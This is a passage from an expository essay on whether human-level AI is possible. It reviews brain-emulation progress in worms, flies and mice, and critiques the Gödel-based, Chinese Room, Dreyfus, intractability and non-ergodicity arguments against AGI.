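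Slides by Shulman, put online by the AI research institute MIRI, list three possible explanations for this pattern. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. The hard part may instead come later, between the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and that of a human. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which every later lineage inherited. In that case the luck came early, and the selection effect hides how rare it was.

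The timing of human evolution gives a little evidence about the second explanation. Evolution may have had to complete several steps that would each normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, however improbable each one was. With four such steps and five billion habitable years, the average gap would be a billion years. Human ancestors went from roughly chimpanzee-like abilities to human ones in several million years, which looks too quick for such a step. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because animals about as intelligent as those ancestors may have existed long before without developing human abilities.

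Even if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, copying evolution's method could take an impractical amount of computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching the computing power of the entire evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend of increasing chip density. Engineers would therefore need shortcuts. Some are obvious, such as not having to evolve an immune system or wait for a generation to grow up, but nobody knows how much these would save. The evolutionary argument makes it more plausible that people could find the program, but it does little to limit how much computing power they might need.

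### Simulated worms, flies and mice

Another approach is to emulate a brain that already works. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, this requires recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring and modelling both on a computer.

Since 1986, biologists have had a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 of them. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that signals in the living worm spread differently from what its anatomy would predict. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome omits, among other things,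 the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Researchers have got further with the fruit fly, even though its brain is hundreds of times larger. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), early models covered only about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons, and researchers had to guess the connections, in some cases from how close together the cells lay. A complete map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple simulation. Every neuron had the same settings. The strength of each connection was the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, found by trial and error, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition. The simulation still predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed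 most of the predictions.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. The simulated brain supplied a few high-level commands, such as turning and walking forward, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company also says the visual input had little influence on behaviour and the model mostly lacked learning and internal states such as hunger.

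The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and used deep learning to train the combination. The worm's wiring could then move the fly's body. When a simulation has been trained this way, a fly that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that its simulated brain is doing what a fly's brain does.

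In September 2026 an international team published another map, this one of the whole central nervous system of a male fly (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for instance, had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

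The October 2026 study by Minnick and colleagues is much better evidence because they did not train the network. They simulated 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly and kept the settings of Shiu's model. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg neurons into steps by a virtual body. Among walls and obstacles, the simulated flies reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number of connections each neuron had, the figure fell to 18 per cent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it fell to 2 per cent. So the fly's success depended on its actual wiring and on responding to what it smelled. The sphinx experiment had given good reason to doubt that this was true of other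 demonstrations.

The same study also shows how much was missing. Outside the body, the researchers tested 15 neural pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven passed in full. One failure involved the escape reflex, which in a living fly uses a direct electrical connection that the map does not record. Smells activated 68 per cent of the cells in a region important for learning, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies. To lower that figure, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of cells to 15 per cent of its original strength.

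Minnick's network leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside its neurons and still finds its way to food, so at least some behaviour survives drastic simplification. That counts against the idea that a simulation is useless until someone has written down the brain's complete equations. But finding a smell requires far less than general intelligence, and flies are an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

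The largest detailed simulation of a mammal's brain is still far from producing behaviour. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, running on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model tracks ion flow and voltage changes in different parts of each cell. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the simulated cortex in a resting state, active but not carrying out a task.

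Mapping the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for the imaging and a further $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of each cell, according to a 2023 estimate cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 1,200 times as many, so checking would cost about $9 trillion to $26 trillion if the cost rose in proportion. Better automatic tracing could cut that enormously, and anyone hoping to map a human brain is relying on it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brain emulation will happen but is probably a few decades away.

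AGI would not require brain emulation. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, but a machine that only has to meet a performance standard can get the same results in another way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) stresses that modern AI architectures are fundamentally different from emulations, despite some shared vocabulary. Their developers have never needed a map of a brain. A successful human emulation would show that AGI is possible in practice, but if every emulation project failed, that would rule out only one way of building it.

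## Do Gödel's theorem, the nature of understanding or the nature of life rule it out?

Some critics think no program could match the human mind, however much computing power it had. They argue from mathematical logic, from what understanding requires, or from what living things can do. Some of these arguments are only about understanding or consciousness, so someone could accept them and still expect machines to perform as well as people.

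### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, together with exact rules for deriving new statements from old ones. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers, so a system for doing arithmetic can also describe its own proofs. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".

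Suppose F did prove G. That proof can be checked within F, so F could also prove that G is provable, which is the opposite of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. G is the statement that F cannot prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this refuted mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. His argument, set out by Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

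1. A machine works by definite rules, so the truths of arithmetic that it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

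An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that this creates a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would miss one. Lucas only wants to show that minds and machines are not the same, so a single difference is enough for him. He doesn't claim that minds are better overall, and he admits that the question the machine can't answer is trivial.

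Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem worked, it would have limited bearing on AGI. Lucas accepted that machines might one day outdo people in nearly every respect. A machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence could still do most economically valuable work. It could also match a well-educated adult, since few adults have ever evaluated a Gödel sentence.

### Do people see that the sentence is true?

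Most critics attack the third step. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and Chalmers's *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) points out that F can prove this conditional statement too. By Gödel's second theorem, however, F cannot prove its own consistency. So a person outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine's system is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls it highly implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent, and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

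*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. It adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no whole number has a certain checkable property. If it were false, a long enough calculation would find a number with that property, contradicting the hypothesis. The enlarged system is therefore consistent only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, so nobody could tell whether the system was consistent.

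A system that captured all of a person's mathematical ability would be even harder to judge. Chalmers notes that it could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, rather than a tidy list of axioms. Nobody could tell by inspecting it whether all its answers would be right. People could therefore be machines without being able to establish that they are consistent.

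Koellner makes this possibility precise. He uses a formal framework with axioms for truth and for what an idealised human mind could prove, and he makes that mind extremely powerful to give Lucas every advantage. In this framework, the mind can be a machine, and can even know that it is one, but it cannot know which machine it is. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

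Lucas argues that any machine that is a plausible model of the mind must be consistent. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, and people are not willing to assert just anything. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, presents this as a dialogue in which he asks the mechanist whether the proposed machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and he rejects it as a model of the mind. If it cannot, there is something it can't prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

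Lucas's argument works only if the mechanist can name the machine and knows what it can prove. But someone can believe that the mind is some machine without knowing which one or what it can prove. Lucas replies that the mechanist has to make the case for mechanism. But he set out to prove mechanism false, and an opponent's failure to prove it true would not show that it is false.

It is also doubtful that people are consistent enough for the argument to work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed that it was wrong for 11 years. Lucas regards such errors as malfunctions, which people correct when they notice them. But a machine could also make and correct errors, and it would not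 need a guarantee of consistency to do mathematics as well as people do.

People have blind spots too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but that does not show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

Gödel himself was more careful. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He believed the mind surpasses machines, but recognised that his theorems did not prove it.

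### Penrose's new argument and his physics

Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he offered a version that does not require anyone to inspect a machine and see that it is consistent. In the restatement by Penrose (1996), a mathematician considers a system F and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to people.
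2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true.
4. I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, which is the sort of thing F′ is supposed to be able to do.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.

Chalmers found this argument much harder to dismiss than its predecessors, but he blames the premise "my methods are sound". A reasoner who is certain of never being wrong will contradict itself when given the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". It sees that believing the sentence would be a mistake and, being certain that it makes no mistakes, concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so now it does believe it. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose's contradiction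 doesn't show that people are not computers.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if its certainty covers only statements that particular computations never stop. Chalmers's sentence is not of that kind. This reply has not persuaded logicians. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions on truth either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, showed that the argument is invalid in a natural formal system he built for it. That system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine.

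Penrose thinks the mind is a product of the brain, so his argument requires the brain to do something no computer can simulate. Known physics does not seem to include any such process. He therefore proposes that a future theory will describe a non-computable process in the collapse of quantum states, the change from several possible outcomes to one definite one. He suggests that brains use this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

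Other scientists were sceptical of the proposal, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections from the 1990s. Stanley Klein argued that quantum effects on nerve signals would be hard to find because the brain is so warm and its proteins so floppy. He added that Penrose had not identified any change to a synapse that only quantum processes could make. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that the argument from Gödel, even if sound, would support the proposed physics.

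Penrose says he has other motivations for his physics. But if the argument from Gödel fails, there is little reason left to think that the brain does anything uncomputable. Quantum effects in microtubules would show that it does only if they followed some new, uncomputable law and also affected what people can do.

The argument from Gödel is about performance, since proving theorems is something people do. Penrose connects it to consciousness because, according to Times Higher Education, he regards understanding as a function of consciousness that computers cannot imitate. If he is right, a machine without consciousness could not fully match human mathematicians. But the case for that link depends heavily on an argument that most logicians reject.

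### Can a trusted machine reason at the human level?

A theorem from September 2025 uses a similar construction and might seem to revive Lucas's conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
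- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

The simplest version of their proof concerns a system, A, that judges whether computer programs eventually stop. They write a program that asks A whether that same program will stop. If A answers yes, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer or declines to answer, the program stops at once.

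If A output "the program stops", that output would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never outputs this, which means that the program does stop. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning to the right answer, but A cannot output it. Retraining A to handle this program would not help, because Panigrahy and Sharan could write a new program that calls the retrained system.

Panigrahy and Sharan state that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. Their theorem does not cover a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, because such a machine is not accurate in their sense, and neither is any human mathematician. They also prove a related result for systems that give probabilities instead of certain answers, but it requires those probabilities to be within 0.25 of the truth for every program on which the system gives an answer.

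Their definition of human-level also demands far more than performance somewhere within the human range. A system fails it by missing a single problem that a person can solve, even a problem designed around that system. Whether it passes can depend on what people believe. If nobody trusted A, nobody could use this proof to solve the puzzle, and the puzzle would not count against A. Once people began to trust A, it would no longer be human-level, even though A had not changed.

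The same argument applies to people. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes, and a program will run forever if she says it will stop, but will stop otherwise. Alice cannot correctly say that it will stop. Her friend Bob, who trusts her, can correctly say so, and so could a computer programmed to assume she is accurate. The difference is between a reasoner and its onlookers, and either could be a person or a machine. The theorem limits how far people can combine perfect accuracy with complete coverage, but it doesn't rule out AGI by any of the four standards.

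### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made a different kind of argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up their symbols by shape in the rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

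Searle would still not understand a word. He argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by their form and has no access to their meaning. He concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that the memorised system understands something that Searle does not, much as a computer can run a second operating system that works differently from its own. Intuition is also a poor guide, since a rulebook that could handle any conversation would be far more complicated than anything a person could memorise.

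If AGI is defined by performance, nobody has to settle whether a machine would understand. In his Chinese room story, Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the story cannot show that a machine would give worse ones. He accepted that a computer could simulate the brain and denied only that it would understand what it was doing.

Some writers nevertheless use the Chinese Room to argue against AGI itself. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on it, among other sources, to argue that current neural networks cannot become AGI because they are insufficient for "genuine understanding". Because this is a conclusion about performance, it also needs the premise that a system without understanding will eventually fail at something. That may be true of particular machines, but the Chinese Room doesn't support it, because the room in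 the thought experiment never fails.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would perform worse than people. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the AI research of his day, in which programmers tried to write down facts about the world and rules for reasoning with them. Dreyfus thought that human intelligence depends mostly on know-how that people cannot state as rules, such as recognising a face, keeping a comfortable distance from someone in conversation or sensing which facts matter in a situation.

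In his view, better rules would not solve the problem, because someone also has to know when each rule applies. A rule for that would need another rule for applying it, and so on. People avoid this regress because they already have bodies, needs and a familiar situation, which make some things stand out as relevant.

The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given an example in 1960. A child is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know the pen must be a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A translation program would need to know this too, along with countless other facts that nobody would think to write down. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

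Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but machine learning offered a way around them. Developers show a neural network many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers improve. Nobody has to write a rule about toy boxes. The computer still follows exact rules, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers and don't describe the skill itself. Similarly, a brain can recognise a face although the laws of chemistry it follows don't describe faces. Dreyfus's regress applies to rules that a program has to interpret to know when to use them, so it doesn't show that arithmetic cannot produce a skill.

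Dreyfus saw that neural networks changed the debate, and he turned to a different objection in a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and a network may generalise in a way that no person would. The brothers suggested that a network might require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to generalise as people do.

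Language models have since weakened this objection too. They learned from text written by people with bodies and picked up enough of their sense of what is relevant to translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's and hold long conversations. Only tests can show how well such learning carries over to unfamiliar situations and to physical skills that people seldom put into words.

### Do minds need to be alive?

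In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman also argue for a limit on what algorithms can do. They say living things can find new uses for what is around them in a way that algorithms cannot. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, because new ones depend on new goals and on whatever else is to hand.

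They argue that an algorithm works within a space of possibilities that its programmer has defined, while an organism has no such fixed space. An organism maintains and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it can recognise an opportunity that nobody specified. They conclude that no algorithm will achieve general intelligence, because general intelligence includes coping with such open-ended situations.

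It seems nobody could list every use of a screwdriver, but a person doesn't need the list to think of wedging a door with one, and neither does a program. It can find a new use by combining simpler things it can already represent, such as shapes, forces and movements. Similarly, people use the finite rules of English grammar to write sentences nobody has written before.

Programs have used objects in ways their programmers did not expect. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes simulated players that learned hide-and-seek by trial and error over millions of games. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and walls. The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to get inside, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

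Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the simulation's physics and the players' possible movements were fixed from the start. That is true, but people also have a fixed set of muscles and live under fixed laws of physics. To rule out AGI, the three authors would have to show that organisms do something a computer could not calculate even from a full description of their physics. Showing that nobody can list all the uses of a tool is not enough. Their point about goals is stronger, because today's AI systems do not have to keep themselves alive and mostly get their goals from people. This makes the systems less autonomous than animals, but they could still be very good at the tasks they are given.

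In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, whereas what brain cells do can't be cleanly separated from what they are made of. Seth also thinks the brain's most basic task is to regulate the body and keep it alive, and that conscious experience is rooted in this task. A program that simulated this regulation would not be keeping anything alive.

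A common reply is to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person would keep behaving as before, and it is hard to say at what point consciousness would disappear. Seth doubts that such replacements are possible, because a living neuron does much more than send signals. That may be a good answer about consciousness, but to match human performance the chips would only have to reproduce what affects behaviour.

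Seth warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness must go together just because they do in people. He allows that AI could become much more intelligent without becoming conscious, and he does not present his view as a limit on what machines can do.

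## Has mathematics shown that learning machines cannot get there?

Developers build today's leading AI systems with machine learning, so a mathematical limit on what machines can learn could put AGI out of reach in practice, even if a suitable program exists. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation. Landgrebe and Smith think even unlimited computation would not help, because human intelligence and its surroundings change in ways that past data cannot capture.

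### Dr Ingenia's problem

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her co-authors grant that human thinking is a form of computation. This makes AGI possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it.

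They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. The examples come from a probability distribution, D. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia can draw samples from D and must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

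Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose half of all behaviours count as human-like, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n². Then A has to do something human-like 50.01 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

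Dr Ingenia has other advantages that real engineers lack. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, some program that meets the standard definitely exists, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore regard the real problem as at least as hard as this one.

They prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a laptop can do almost instantly. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take 40,000 years on a supercomputer that does 10^18 steps a second. The proof relies on a standard assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe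 the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, along with a size limit k. They also promise that one of these two statements is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x correctly every time.
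- **Chance:** no program that short, however slow, is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^a) of the time, where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

If n is 10,000 and a is 1/2, the extra term in the chance case is 1/2^100, or about one in 10^30. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling a perfectly predictable sequence from an essentially unpredictable one is intractable. Ciphers give some idea of why. A well-encrypted message looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key, even though a short program produced it.

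Now suppose that someone had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on the samples to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

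In the perfect case, M must sometimes find a program that beats chance, so enough repetitions will produce one, but in the chance case no such program exists. Testing for one is feasible, since a few hundred million fresh samples would reveal an advantage of 0.01 percentage points, and the number needed grows only as a power of n. A fast M would therefore give a fast solution to a problem that has none, so no fast M exists, which is the Ingenia theorem.

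Van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from the theorem. They say that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but fails under rigorous testing. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way of making and joining the parts would be a tractable way of making the whole. Finally, they argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure for finding it, which the theorem excludes.

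### Is human behaviour that hard to learn?

The weak point is the distribution D. The paper describes it as human behaviour, but the formal problem doesn't require it to come from people. In the reduction, M has to learn from whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, including samples that look like encrypted noise. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that a short program could reproduce. This doesn't rule out a fast method for learning the human one.

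Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this objection in 2024 and restated it in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Guerzhoy argues that the proof shows some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions, but not that human-level language is one of them.

His original reply compares this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a long logical formula true. No known method does this quickly for every formula, but many formulas are easy. For example, if a formula is a list of conditions that each mention at most two variables, a computer can solve it quickly however long the list is. We can therefore infer little about a particular formula from the fact that satisfiability is hard in general.

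Human behaviour seems to be one of the easier cases because it is highly structured. Similar situations usually call for similar actions, and the same words and customs recur. *counting arguments and ai* argues more generally that the problems people want to solve are also rarely random and often resemble each other, so a technique that works on one often works on others.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The proof applies if the photographs are called "situations" and the labels "behaviours". Yet neural networks now pick the right category about nine times in ten, compared with once in a thousand for random guessing.

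The authors have a possible answer, because they distinguish narrow tasks, such as chess, from abilities that people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of a later article by van Rooij and Guest, allows that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, and labelling photographs could be one of those. But the proof doesn't use this distinction. Its formal problem contains strings of digits and a way to sample them, but no measure of how many areas of life the strings cover. An argument that general abilities are harder to learn than narrow ones would need more mathematics.

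The paper's reading of the theorem is also hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. The paper concludes that existing systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's very low standard, which is to beat random guessing by a small margin. But a chatbot that answers a question sensibly most of the time is far above that standard, since a random string of letters almost never answers anything. The paper also says that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many" situations, but this is compatible with high accuracy. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 possible situations, so a system that failed in one in a billion would still fail in about 10^21 of them.

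*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mostly concern deterministic, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. That seems too strong, since the Ingenia theorem also covers methods that use randomness, and people rely on computational difficulty whenever they send a payment over the internet. Cryptographers deliberately choose hard cases, though, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn, and children have to learn it.

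Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to prove something about human behaviour in particular, and accounting for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. A bias that is useless for breaking ciphers may be very useful for learning language. Restricting the proof to an especially hard subset of human behaviour would not avoid the problem, because someone would then have to define that subset.

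Children show how much bias can matter. They learn to act like the people around them within a few years, from a modest sample of human behaviour. They presumably could not do the same with arbitrary strings of digits. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that most of this ability evolved before the child was born. That may be true, but then the question is whether engineers can find biases that work as well, which the theorem does not address.

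Guerzhoy adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, either this was an exponentially unlikely event or P equals NP. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. It is easier to drop the claim that producing them is intractable, because neither evolution nor engineers have to solve every case of a hard problem.

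Van Rooij and Guest do not discuss this objection. They treat the theorem as established and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In their draft, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way. In the published version, they changed this to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to approximations that cover many domains. The new wording is closer to a claim about resources, but it does not connect the theorem to human behaviour.

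### What non-ergodic means

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence and its environment because both are non-ergodic. Their argument does not depend on how long a calculation takes.

A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

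The left side is the average of X along a single history as the time T grows. The right side is the expected value of X across all possible histories. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic in this sense. One person who tosses it a million times will get about half heads, and so will a million people who each toss it once.

Each person in a large group has a bag containing two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. Each draws one coin at random and keeps tossing it. Half of all the tosses come up heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails. No individual history matches the overall average, so the process is non-ergodic.

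*Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows a more surprising example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which suggests that wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose about half. Each win and loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor for one round is

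√0.9 ≈ 0.949

and a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. Two rounds are enough to see how both can be true. Starting from $100, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, yet three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is more than $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

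Someone who looked only at the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to them. An AI that learned averages from many people's histories could make the same mistake when it had to act within one person's history.

### What a learning system can guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the standard theory of how systems generalise. A developer chooses a function f that makes the average error on n training examples small:

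R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the output f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ. What the developer really wants is a small expected error on cases that the system has not seen:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

With enough data and a suitable method, the training error is a good estimate of this expected error, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they don't, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. A driving system trained only on dry Californian roads may have an excellent record there and still fail the first time it drives in snow.

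Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour of human intelligence, because the process that generates it is non-ergodic. In their view, the situations a machine faces will always differ from those it was trained on.

This argument confuses being non-ergodic with being impossible to learn. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but its rules never change, so a program can learn them from past rounds and use them in later ones. It can even work out how to profit if players are allowed to stake just a quarter of their wealth each time. A win then adds 12.5 per cent and a loss takes away 10 per cent, so one of each multiplies wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and the typical player slowly gets richer. The trick coins are also non-ergodic, yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the rest.

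Distribution shift can also happen without any non-ergodic process. A program that learned from a fair die will do badly with a loaded one, although throws of either die are ergodic. So non-ergodicity does not show that a machine cannot learn a process, and the danger of distribution shift has to be judged separately.

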